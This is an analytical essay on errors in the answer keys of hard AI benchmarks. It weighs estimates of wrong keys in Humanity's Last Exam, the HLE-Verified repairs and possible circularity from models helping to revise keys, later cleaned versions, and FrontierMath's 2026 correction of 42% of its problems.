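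They already had an estimate for the benchmark as a whole. Before release they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The students' objections went back and forth between the students, the organisers and the question writers until all of them agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar weaknesses, such as open-ended wording or a reliance on rounded numbers, and repeated the exercise on a fresh sample of 200. They arrived at an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the published questions. On 200 questions the margin is about 5 points, so the range runs from roughly 10% to 20%. (No whole number of questions out of 200 makes 15.4%, so the organisers must have left some out or adjusted the raw count.)

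For their reply, the organisers ran a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers for each question and an author rebuttal. The disagreement rate was about 18%. They say the rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method and result.

This accounts for much of the gap. FutureHouse's sample of 150 gives a range of 22% to 36%, which includes 25% but not 18%. The match isn't perfect evidence that the two sides measured the same thing, because the organisers included health questions and FutureHouse left out questions with images. In the ampule case, at least, FutureHouse had more than one person's opinion. The organisers also don't state how many questions or reviewers their check involved, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 18%. With 200 questions, it would be about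 5 points.

The choice of figure matters a good deal for top-scoring models. The score ceiling in these subjects is about 82% if 18% of the keys are wrong, but 71% if 29% are wrong.

### What one dissenter is worth

The organisers argue that these questions need several experts, because one reviewer may miss a fact that another knows. They are right that counting a key as wrong whenever a single reviewer rejects it can greatly overstate the number of wrong keys. The table covers 1,000 questions, 150 of which have wrong keys. Each reviewer catches 80% of the wrong keys and mistakenly rejects 15% of the sound ones, and reviewers err independently. In the last row, the question writer persuades the reviewers to drop a quarter of their correct objections and three-quarters of their mistaken ones. All these rates are invented for illustration.

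| When a question counts as disputed | Wrong keys flagged (of 150) | Sound keys flagged (of 850) | Share of all questions flagged | Share of flagged keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 120 | 128 | 25% | 48% |
| At least one of two reviewers objects | 144 | 236 | 38% | 38% |
| Both reviewers object | 96 | 19 | 12% | 83% |
| Both object and the writer fails to persuade them | 72 | 5 | 8% | 94% |

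With one reviewer, the disagreement rate is 25% although only 15% of the keys are wrong, and about half of the flagged keys are correct. Correct keys outnumber wrong ones by nearly six to one, so a modest rate of false alarms produces as many mistaken objections as valid ones. Adding a second reviewer and flagging a key if either one objects increases the overcount. The organisers' phrase "just one dissenting expert" could describe either of the first two rows.

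A consensus rule instead underestimates the error rate. When both reviewers have to object, the rate falls to 12%, below the true 15%, because 54 of the 150 wrong keys are missed by at least one reviewer. Adding the author rebuttal lowers it to 8%, about half the true share. Nearly all the keys that this last rule flags are wrong, so it is good for deciding which answers to change but poor for estimating how many are wrong.

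Reviewers who share a source can undercount further. Two pharmacists who both rely on the California slide would both approve the ampule answer.

Every question in the organisers' 18% had at least one dissenter, so it also belongs to their 25%. Therefore 18 of every 25 first objections, or 72%, held up after the other reviewers' checks and the author's reply. In the table, fewer than half held up after a second reviewer's check (115 of 248). If FutureHouse's objections had held up at the 72% rate, its 29% would have fallen to about 21%.

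If 25% is the rate at which one reviewer objects, and 18% is the rate at which two equally skilled, independent reviewers both object, then between 17% and 35% of the keys must be wrong. The low end applies if reviewers catch every wrong key, and the high end if they never reject a sound one. The lower limit holds because reviewers who err independently will seldom both reject the same sound key, so most joint objections must be correct.

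Real reviewers don't err independently. If only one of them knows the decades-old paper that confirms a key, the others can all wrongly reject it. Such mistakes would bring the share below 17%, but an author rebuttal should catch many of them because the writer can produce the paper. A true rate of around a fifth in these subjects fits both sides' evidence better than 10% or 30%.

### Answers that come from the laboratory

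The organisers also point to the questions that draw on contributors' own experiments. This is a good reply to a reviewer who has merely found nothing in the literature about an answer, because a contributor may have seen a reaction give an unexpected product for years without publishing the result.

This reply is much weaker against evidence that contradicts the key. An unpublished experiment can be right and the literature wrong, but then a reader has only the contributor's word against a paper that other scientists could examine. The organisers don't say how many of the disputed questions rest on unpublished work, though they could find out, since they know who wrote each question. Of the two answers discussed above, one comes from the history of a famous element and the other from a published standard, so neither depends on an unpublished experiment.

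The argument is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's stated standards. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and experts in the field should accept the answers. An answer that outside experts can't verify fails that standard even if it is true. Questions with such answers are uncertain items rather than errors in the answer key. If FutureHouse's headline figure includes some of them, reclassifying them would lower the figure but wouldn't increase the number of questions with a confirmed answer.

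### The most plausible option

The organisers explain that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options given. They say some outside reviewers misunderstood this and looked for sources that would support the answer on its own.

One of FutureHouse's examples shows what is at stake. The question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on". The options are nectar, fungus, the pollen of one plant, the leaves of another, a kind of aphid, and two combinations. The key is nectar. The rationale says that several papers record it, and that the pollen, leaf and aphid options all name species found only in New Zealand, where no snakefly has ever turned up. (The *Encyclopedia of Insects* does report that people once introduced snakeflies to New Zealand, but that they didn't establish themselves. The rationale is thus slightly wrong, which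 probably doesn't affect the answer.)

FutureHouse found no record of a snakefly eating nectar. A study of stomach contents in snakeflies and their relatives had found aphids and occasionally pollen. A review mentioned nectar-feeding in some of these relatives but not in snakeflies.

Nectar is a fairly plausible choice among the options. The geography leaves only nectar and fungus, and an insect with pollen in its stomach has presumably visited a flower. The stomach study is also poor evidence against nectar, because a liquid would leave little trace in a preserved insect. But the question is about what somebody has recorded, and a plausible answer may never have been recorded. FutureHouse conceded that the papers behind the rationale might exist. The question's writer could settle the matter by naming one, so an author rebuttal would be useful here. Until then, the evidence against the key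 is mostly a failure to find support, which is hard to call direct conflict.

The organisers' point is therefore partly valid, but it can explain little of the 29%. Only about 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice. If that share holds in chemistry and biology, and FutureHouse's objections were spread evenly over both formats, throwing out every objection to a multiple-choice key would lower the figure from 29% to 22%. The oganesson and ampule questions are not multiple-choice. Even when the answer is the most plausible option, specialists still need to agree on which option that is. The benchmark's rules forbid questions that depend on subjective interpretation.

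### The comparison with physicians

The organisers' last argument is that experts often disagree, so a rate of 15% or 18% is not unusual. They compare the 15.4% with rates from four older datasets: Natural Questions (Wikipedia articles), VQA (photographs), CoQA (short passages) and SNLI (pairs of sentences). Disagreement about what a photograph shows is a poor standard for judging a key that is supposed to hold one expert answer per question. A given disagreement rate also lowers the highest achievable score by the same amount, whether or not that rate is common elsewhere.

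For health questions they cite HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians grade AI models' replies to medical conversations. Each grade records whether a physician thought a reply met a stated criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians in 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. HealthBench's makers report lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because their measure gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as the common one.

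Unlike reviewers of an answer key, the physicians had no keyed answer to confirm or reject. They judged, for example, whether a reply had asked for enough context (where they split most often, in 30% of cases) or had expressed suitable caution (19%). HealthBench's rate measures how often two physicians disagree with each other, while the organisers' 18% measures how often a group of reviewers ends up against the key. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the HealthBench cases, so nearly every split is one against one. If any of the organisers' figures is comparable to HealthBench's rate, it is the 25% that counts single dissenters.

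The evidence on why physicians disagreed is less favourable to the organisers. For part of the dataset, a separate group of physicians had marked whether each conversation involved real medical uncertainty or only a gap that better information or clearer wording would close. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, but in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. By analogy, a high disagreement rate in Humanity's Last Exam would point to badly specified questions, which the organisers could fix, more than to the inherent difficulty of medicine. The analogy is limited because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

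Other results in the same paper support the organisers' position. Very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others, and removing the grades of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so good reviewers also disagree on particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a finding that pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy on two occasions gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If one expert's verdict on a hard case is that unstable, a single dissent shouldn't count for much, and the organisers have good reason to want more than one reviewer.

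### Interests, and a figure from physics

Both sides had something to gain from their numbers. FutureHouse doesn't sell answer keys, but its agents lose marks when a key contradicts the literature they search. It had also announced its own benchmark, BixBench, in March 2025, four months before the audit. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI funded Humanity's Last Exam, ran the check used to defend it, and chose the counting rule. The question writers are co-authors of the paper that contains the defence. Because the organisers would have preferred a number smaller than 18% and used a rule that tends to undercount, their figure is most useful as a sign that the true rate isn't much lower.

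*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a later paper by researchers who weren't party to the dispute, used physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam to study how AI models reason. The researchers kept only text questions that had a short exact answer and required several steps of reasoning, and read 99 of them closely. They found that the keyed answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them (16%, with a margin of error of about 7 points), and reported these to the organisers.

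They also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions, some because the problem was ill-posed or contradicted itself. If none of those 11 were among the 16, up to 27 of the 99 questions had some fault. Ansari and colleagues found an even higher share of faulty questions in their physics audit (86 of 202, or 43%), but they also counted ambiguous wording and missing conventions as faults, while the 16% covers only answers that are wrong or impossible.

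## Repairing Humanity's Last Exam after release

FutureHouse audited two subjects, and the exam's organisers checked samples. Researchers at Alibaba and its Qwen language-model team went through all 2,500 questions, rewrote many of them, and released the result as HLE-Verified in February 2026. The organisers have also released two cleaned-up versions, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond.

### An early clean-up

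The organisers made their first repairs before FutureHouse's audit. According to Phan and colleagues on the benchmark's Scale AI page, they began with 2,700 public questions and ran a "bug bounty" inviting readers to report errors. The bounty ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers removed every error that readers had correctly flagged.

They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. If a model matched the answer key only when it had a search tool, a person reviewed the question and decided whether to drop it. They replaced some of the removed questions with ones from a backup pool, and the exam settled at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

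Removing the searchable questions made the exam harder for models, but it may have slightly raised the share of wrong answers in the key. When a model finds the keyed answer by searching, some published source probably supports that answer. Dropping those questions therefore removes mostly correct answers and leaves the wrong ones in, much as the model filter does. It also removes the answers that FutureHouse could most easily have confirmed from the literature.

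### How HLE-Verified was made

In the first of two stages, Zhai and colleagues decided whether each question was usable as released. Outside experts gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the question, the answer and the rationale. A question passed if it was consistent and gave enough information to determine the answer. It could leave a convention unstated only if that convention was standard in the field. An answer passed if it was correct, including its units and format. The verdict on the rationale mainly helped reveal problems in the question or answer.

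Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and another model compared their final answers with the key. A match on a multiple-choice question is weak support for the key, because a model guessing at random among five options has an 83% chance of matching it at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.8⁸). Support is much stronger when a model matches the key on an exact-match question, such as one whose answer is a number with several digits.

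Alibaba's own reviewers weighed the experts' verdicts against the models' answers. They kept a question unchanged only if they had positive reasons, beyond finding no fault, to think that both the question and the answer were right.

The second stage dealt with questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two outside teams independently proposed corrections, each fixing the question first, then the solution, then the answer. If a repair would have changed what the question was meant to test, the team marked the question as beyond repair. Models could also propose corrections. Internal experts then chose one version or combined several, with as few edits as possible, and marked any question they couldn't settle as uncertain.

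The experts were mostly researchers with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the two repair teams reached the same answer, which would have been useful evidence about the new key.

The process also did not include an author rebuttal. This matters when an answer comes from a contributor's own laboratory, because a careful checker who cannot ask the contributor would mark the answer as uncertain, and a less careful one might "correct" it to match the textbooks.

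### What "revised" means

In the later version of their paper, Zhai and colleagues kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. In an earlier version, they had kept 641, revised 1,170 and left the same number uncertain, so a net 27 questions moved from revised to kept.

The checkers kept only about a quarter of the exam unrevised, but many of the questions they revised had correct answers. Of the 1,170 revised questions in the earlier version, 624 had a change to the question or the answer. In the other 546, the checkers corrected only the rationale, which has no effect on grading. Together with the 641 kept questions, that makes 1,187 items, or 47% of the exam, with both the question and the answer unchanged since release.

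Even among the 624, not every answer was wrong. One chemistry question gives the mass of a complex made of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, and a solver has to identify the lipid. The question's writer used wrong molecular masses, so no lipid fitted. With corrected masses, the complex weighs 101,553 daltons and each lipid molecule weighs 1,501, which points to cardiolipin. Zhai and colleagues recorded faults in the question and the rationale but none in the answer.

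The 624 questions make up 25% of the exam. The overall share of faulty questions depends on what one assumes about the 689 uncertain ones.

| Treatment of the 689 uncertain questions | Share with a faulty question or answer | Score ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as sound | 25% | 75% |
| Leave them out | 34% | 66% |
| Count them as faulty | 53% | 47% |

The organisers' estimate of 15.4% is well below all three. This may be partly because the organisers measured how often experts rejected the answer, while Zhai and colleagues also counted repairs to a question's notation or wording. Some of those repairs may have fixed flaws that would not have misled a competent reader.

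### Faults by subject

Zhai and colleagues also break down by subject the questions that failed the first stage, and discuss the results as approximate shares rather than counts.

| Subject | Verdict on the keyed answer, among questions that failed the first stage | Share of answer faults that were plainly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35–40% faulty, few uncertain | 89.4% |
| Biology and medicine | 35–40% faulty, few uncertain | 97.2% |
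| Chemistry | 65–70% sound | 69.4% |
| Computer science | 65–70% sound | 78.1% |
| Physics | 30–35% sound, many uncertain | 80.0% |

The last column separates plainly wrong answers from incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones. Across all subjects, about 90% of the faulty answers were plainly wrong. For example, one biology question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The original answer was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The checkers changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

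The biology figure allows a rough comparison with FutureHouse's. About 74% of all questions failed the first stage (1,859 of 2,500 in the earlier version). If biology questions failed at that rate, and 35% to 40% of the failures had faulty answers, then 26% to 30% of all biology and medicine answers were faulty. FutureHouse's figure for biology and chemistry together was 29%, and the organisers' was 18%. The new estimate is much closer to FutureHouse's, but it depends on the assumed failure rate and excludes chemistry, where the faulty share seems to have been lower.

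The checkers left a large share of the physics questions unresolved. The pattern was similar in the humanities and engineering, but it is more surprising in physics, which was one of the subjects the repair teams concentrated on because independent experts can reproduce an answer. Ansari and colleagues' physicists did reach verdicts on the physics questions they reviewed, and mostly found fault with the question or the answer key. Many of the same faults are probably still in HLE-Verified, labeled "uncertain".

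The physics percentages may also rest on very few cases. Missing information made up 57.1% of the faults in physics questions, which is what 4 out of 7 would give. Zhai and colleagues describe the number of recorded physics faults as relatively small.

### Scores before and after the repairs

Zhai and colleagues ran seven models on the old and new versions, using only questions without images and averaging five attempts at each. (The abstract of the paper's later version mentions eight models, but the table of results has seven.) In the table below, "repaired questions" are the 572 text-only items whose question or answer changed. The last column is an estimate of each model's score on the 1,586 text-only items that didn't change. It assumes that the full text-only set has 2,158 questions, the number that Artificial Analysis counts in the original exam.

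| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, HLE-Verified | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
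| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Scores on the repaired questions rose by 30 to 40 points. Scores on the whole set rose by about 8 to 11 points, or 7 to 10 according to the paper's summary. The gain on the whole set is almost exactly what the repaired questions alone would produce. Those questions make up 26.5% of the set (572 of 2,158), so GPT-5.2's 38-point gain on them would raise its overall score by 10.1 points. The reported increase is 9.95.

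This arithmetic works only if the "full" version of HLE-Verified still includes the 689 uncertain questions with their original keys. Despite the dataset's name, a score on the full version therefore covers some unverified questions, and a score on verified questions alone requires leaving those 689 out.

The seven models ranked in the same order on both versions, except that the new version broke a tie. The gap between the best and worst models shrank only from 20.5 points to 19.2. The repairs changed these models' scores considerably but hardly affected how the models compared with one another.

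Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores on both the full set and the repaired questions, which may be a copying error. Some of the gains also differ by up to about 1 point between the paper's table and its text. Neither issue affects the general result, but small gaps between models in this table are weak evidence of a real difference.

Zhai and colleagues also report that the models became better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. This is hardly separate evidence for the new key. If a model's stated confidence stays at 80% while its score rises by 38 points, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by about as much, whether the new key is right or merely agrees with the model.

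The result affects how to interpret the exam's original findings. Phan and colleagues took the models' high calibration errors as strong evidence that the models were making things up. But if 25% of the answer key were wrong, even someone who answered every question correctly and with complete certainty would have a calibration error of about 25. The earliest models had errors above 80, so wrong keys can explain only part of their overconfidence.

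### Did the models help to write their own answer key?

Models helped determine which keys were wrong and what the right answers were. Zhai and colleagues then scored models against the new keys and presented the higher scores as a sign that the old keys had made the models' scores too low. If the checkers tended to replace the original answer with the one most models gave, scores would rise even where the original answer was right and the models were wrong.

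In the second stage, according to the paper's appendix, one model received the question, the original answer and rationale, and earlier responses from other models, and was told to produce the correct answer. Another acted as "final adjudicator" and chose among three proposed repairs or rejected them all. A third audited the result. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a way to reach a consensus among models. They don't name the models, so readers can't tell whether any were among the seven they later scored.

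Zhai and colleagues reply that the models supplied only supporting evidence. Repeated failure by several strong models could prompt experts to recheck a question, but agreement among models didn't count as proof, and human experts made the final decision. This rule is sensible, but an expert who has seen three models give the same answer with fluent explanations may find it hard to disagree. How well the rule worked depends on how often experts overruled the models, which Zhai and colleagues don't report.

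Even if the experts judged every case well, the models' answers affected which cases the experts reviewed twice. A wrong key was more likely to get a second review if the models' answers differed from it. The wrong keys that remain are therefore more likely to match models' wrong answers, which raises scores.

The scores on the repaired questions fit the objection, though they don't prove it. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 2 percentage points higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the repaired questions right and 24% of the unchanged ones. Scores also varied much less on the repaired questions, from 43% to 52%, compared with 24% to 48% on the unchanged ones. New keys that just matched the models' usual answers would produce this pattern.

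But the model filter would have the same effect, because it let in questions with wrong keys no matter how easy they were. Once someone corrects the key to an easy question, weak models do nearly as well on it as strong ones. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which must have wrong keys that lower every model's score.

Suppose circularity left one in ten of the 572 repaired questions with a new key that is wrong but matches every model's answer. That would add up to 10 points to a model's score on the repaired questions and up to 2.7 points on the full set. For circularity to explain the entire gain, about a third of the new keys would have to be mistakes that the models share. That seems unlikely after two teams of experts had worked on them, but an inflation of a few points is quite possible.

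Zhai and colleagues also compared the models' confidence on faulty questions before and after repair. Average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. This comparison avoids the circularity because it doesn't use the answer key. The rise suggests that the rewritten questions were clearer, but it can't show that the new answers are right. Where the checkers changed only the answer, the model is given the same question as before, so its confidence shouldn't change.

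Better evidence comes from repairs that a reader can check without trusting any model. One mathematics question concerns a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space, written H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹ ⊗ O(2)), and asks for its dimension. A standard result called the Euler sequence gives the dimension as the difference between two simpler ones:

(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the new key. The old one disagreed with direct counts for small n.

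A physics repair also passes a check. The question is about an exciton, an electron in a semiconductor bound to the gap left by another electron. The original solution confused several energies and gave a negative value for one that must be positive. The repaired solution gives binding energies of 2 electronvolts for the first level and 0.08 for the third. These match the usual formula for level n in a two-dimensional material, R/(n − ½)², with R equal to 0.5, which gives 0.5/0.25 for the first level and 0.5/6.25 for the third.

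Other repairs are easier to dispute. One changed the key for the speculative decoding question from "less than 1" to exactly 1. Another changed the answer to a question about the minimum number of page reads and writes in a database operation that reads one table in chunks and scans a second table once per chunk. The original answer assumed that the query's conditions made the tables smaller. Zhai and colleagues rejected this because the query had to run "without materialization", that is, without storing intermediate results. They used the full table sizes and got 465.

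However, a database can discard unwanted rows as it reads them and hold only the rest in memory, without storing an intermediate table. The first table then fills fewer chunks, so the second needs fewer scans. If the question allows this, 465 may not be the minimum. The original answer could still have been wrong for another reason, but the example shows that a repair can depend on one of two possible readings of a question. Zhai and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate good repairs, so the repairs they didn't highlight may include more that specialists would dispute.

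The most direct test would be to have new specialists solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer. With 100 questions and a disagreement rate around 20%, the margin of error would be about 8 points, small enough to tell whether the new keys are much more reliable than the old ones. An easier step would be to publish, for each changed answer, whether a person or a model first proposed it. If specialists rejected the models' proposals more often than the experts', the objection would be correct.

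Alibaba's commercial interest is a lesser worry, because its model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points on the full set, slightly less than the average gain of 9.0.

### HLE-Rolling

The organisers first responded to complaints about the answer key with HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that they keep updating. On the exam's page at Scale AI, Phan and colleagues announced that the Center for AI Safety had released a new version dated 17 September 2026. They say the organisers had cleaned up the questions over the previous year through internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The aim is to give researchers something to move to once leading models reach the "noise ceiling", or score ceiling, of the original.

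The organisers have one clear advantage over Alibaba because they know who wrote each question and can ask them about it. The announcement doesn't mention whether they did. It also doesn't state how many answers they corrected or how they decided that an answer was wrong, so readers can't use it to estimate the new key's error rate. HLE-Verified has more open problems on record largely because its makers described their process in far more detail.

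The September version also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve, which could undo some of the cleaning. Models' answers match the keys on the easy questions, so few of those keys are likely to be wrong. Phan and colleagues describe the reserve as equal in quality to the original public questions, which had an error rate of at least 15% by most estimates.

Replacing easy questions with reserve questions can raise the share of wrong keys. To take invented numbers, suppose cleaning had reduced the wrong keys among 2,500 questions to 125, or 5%. If the organisers then replaced 300 correctly keyed easy questions with 300 reserve questions, and 20% of those had wrong keys, the number of wrong keys would rise by 60 to 185, or 7.4%. Checking the reserve questions as carefully as the rest would prevent this, and the organisers may have done so.

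The organisers had kept the reserve private so that they could test whether models had been tuned to the public questions. The swap also leaves fewer questions for that test.

### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, it makes up 10% of version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Errors in the answer key that lowered a model's HLE-Diamond score by 5 points would lower its index score by half a point, which could matter when the leading models are close together.

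It is unclear how the organisers chose the 1,000 questions or who checked the answers. The name is similar to GPQA Diamond, but that set had a stated selection rule. Without a comparable rule, readers cannot judge the quality of the answers from the name.

Zhai and colleagues counted 1,187 questions that were sound as released and had sound answers, so there were enough to choose from. If HLE-Diamond draws only on the original 2,500 questions, comparing it with the labels in HLE-Verified would be a quick first check. If most of HLE-Diamond's questions were among the 1,187, two groups would have independently approved most of the set, provided that the organisers hadn't used those labels to choose them. Any of the 689 uncertain questions in HLE-Diamond would be the obvious ones to check first.

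### Scores against the ceiling

On the original exam without tools, the best models now answer a little over half of the questions correctly. The highest score on Scale AI's page in November 2026 was 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. In August, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking on the text-only questions with 55.5%. Scores are much higher with tools. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

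The last figure helps narrow down the error rate. If every uncertain question in HLE-Verified had a wrong key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 47%. A model could reach 74% only by giving the same wrong answer as the key on more than a quarter of the exam. Most of the uncertain questions must therefore have the right key, unless the model had seen the official answers in training or through its search tool.

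If Zhai and colleagues are right about every question they considered faulty, the ceiling is 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has almost reached it. The practical limit is somewhat higher because models sometimes match the key on faulty questions. The best of the seven models Zhai and colleagues tested matched it on 20% of them. A model that did the same and answered every other question correctly would score about 80%. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% puts the ceiling nearer 85%. The best model therefore has perhaps 5 to 10 points left to gain on the original exam with tools, and at least 20 without them.

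A flat score doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 45.4% for the new model and 45.7% for its predecessor, although the new model does better on all six of the other benchmarks listed. Both scores are far below any likely ceiling, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

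Fewer scores are available for the newer versions. The highest in the HLE-Verified paper is 48.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken that generation. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

That is about what we would expect from a cleaner key. If 15% of the original keys are wrong, a model that scores 55% on the original and never matches a wrong key would score 65% on a random set of sound questions. If 25% are wrong, it would score 73%. But Claude Opus 5.5 is a different model from the ones that scored 55%, and the organisers may have picked questions for difficulty as well as soundness. Running one model on both sets, and comparing its answers on the questions they share, would show how much of the difference comes from the key.

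## FrontierMath and answers a computer can check

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems it had built with funding from OpenAI. The answer key should have been one of the most reliable of any hard benchmark, because a mathematical answer follows from the question by an argument that anyone with enough skill and time can check. It doesn't depend on an unpublished experiment or on which of two conflicting papers is right. For example, one of the repairs to Humanity's Last Exam that readers can confirm for themselves is a formula from pure mathematics.

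### One exact answer

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark of the same name in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The first three tiers contain 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. In 2025, Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 harder problems.

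Each problem has one exact answer, either a whole number or an object such as a matrix or a formula. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model under test can run its own Python code while it works. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer within 30 seconds, and a verification script compares the result with the known solution. The script can use SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise 1/(3√6) and √6/18 as the same number. The AI grader in the physics audit marked that kind of match as wrong.

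Besiroglu and colleagues also wanted "guessproof" answers, with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. This helps anyone who checks the key, because two people who separately arrive at the same twelve-digit number have almost certainly solved the same problem or made the same mistake. Two people guessing on a five-option question would agree a fifth of the time.

The FrontierMath format also requires writers to reduce a long argument to a single number, so overlooking one case makes the answer wrong. A proof with the same gap may still contain the right idea, and a referee can ask the author to fill it.

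### Pay and review

Epoch's 2024 job advert, reposted by Effective Altruism New Zealand as *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. The reward for Tier 4 was much higher, at $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. To finish the set, Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025. They worked in groups of six and produced ten problems that the model couldn't solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Symposium* (2025) asked participants to prepare a problem from their own research beforehand and discuss its design with the colleagues whose fields were closest to theirs.

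The Tier 4 reward was paid for problems on which models' answers did not match the key, so a problem with a wrong key could easily earn it unless a reviewer noticed the error.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that no shortcut led to the answer. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues don't give the size of the subsample, so readers can't work out the margin of error, which would be about 4 percentage points for 100 problems. They call the error rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks and promise more expert review and more rewards for finding errors.

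Thorough review of such problems is slow. GPQA's validators needed about a quarter of an hour to attempt a question without seeing the answer, but a research-level problem can take days. Reading the writer's solution is quicker but makes the check less independent.

Secrecy also kept the number of checkers small. The Tier 4 mathematicians signed an agreement to discuss the project only over the messaging app Signal, so that no AI company could pick up the problems from e-mail. OpenAI owns the 300 core problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch can't share them without OpenAI's written permission. So an outside group couldn't download the answer key and audit it the way FutureHouse had with Humanity's Last Exam.

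Outsiders could examine only the few public samples, and they don't seem to have looked very hard. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist says it took five minutes to notice that the first public sample, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written. The problem's writer agreed that one formula was nonsense, and Epoch's website now has a corrected version. But the writer had heard of models getting approximately correct answers, which suggests that the models had worked out the intended question.

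### From 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch's estimates of the error rate changed little in the first year and then rose steeply.

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random subsample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch's figure for the original release | 7% |
| May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before people had checked all the flags | about a third |
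| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed in version 2 | 42% |

The 7% comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). At the time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and it used 10% as a cautious upper figure.

More faults appeared in January 2026, when Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. One was in the grading program and another in the wording of a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch dealt with the grading fault by re-marking the answers it had saved, and five models or model settings gained a point. Epoch couldn't reuse the saved answers to the badly worded problem because the models had answered a different question. It therefore ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%, and only two got it right.

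In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

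So AI models did much of the searching, and people were to make the final decisions. The final count exceeds a third of the set by about 30 problems. Either the AI-assisted review continued after the May notice, or the human reviewers found faults that the models missed.

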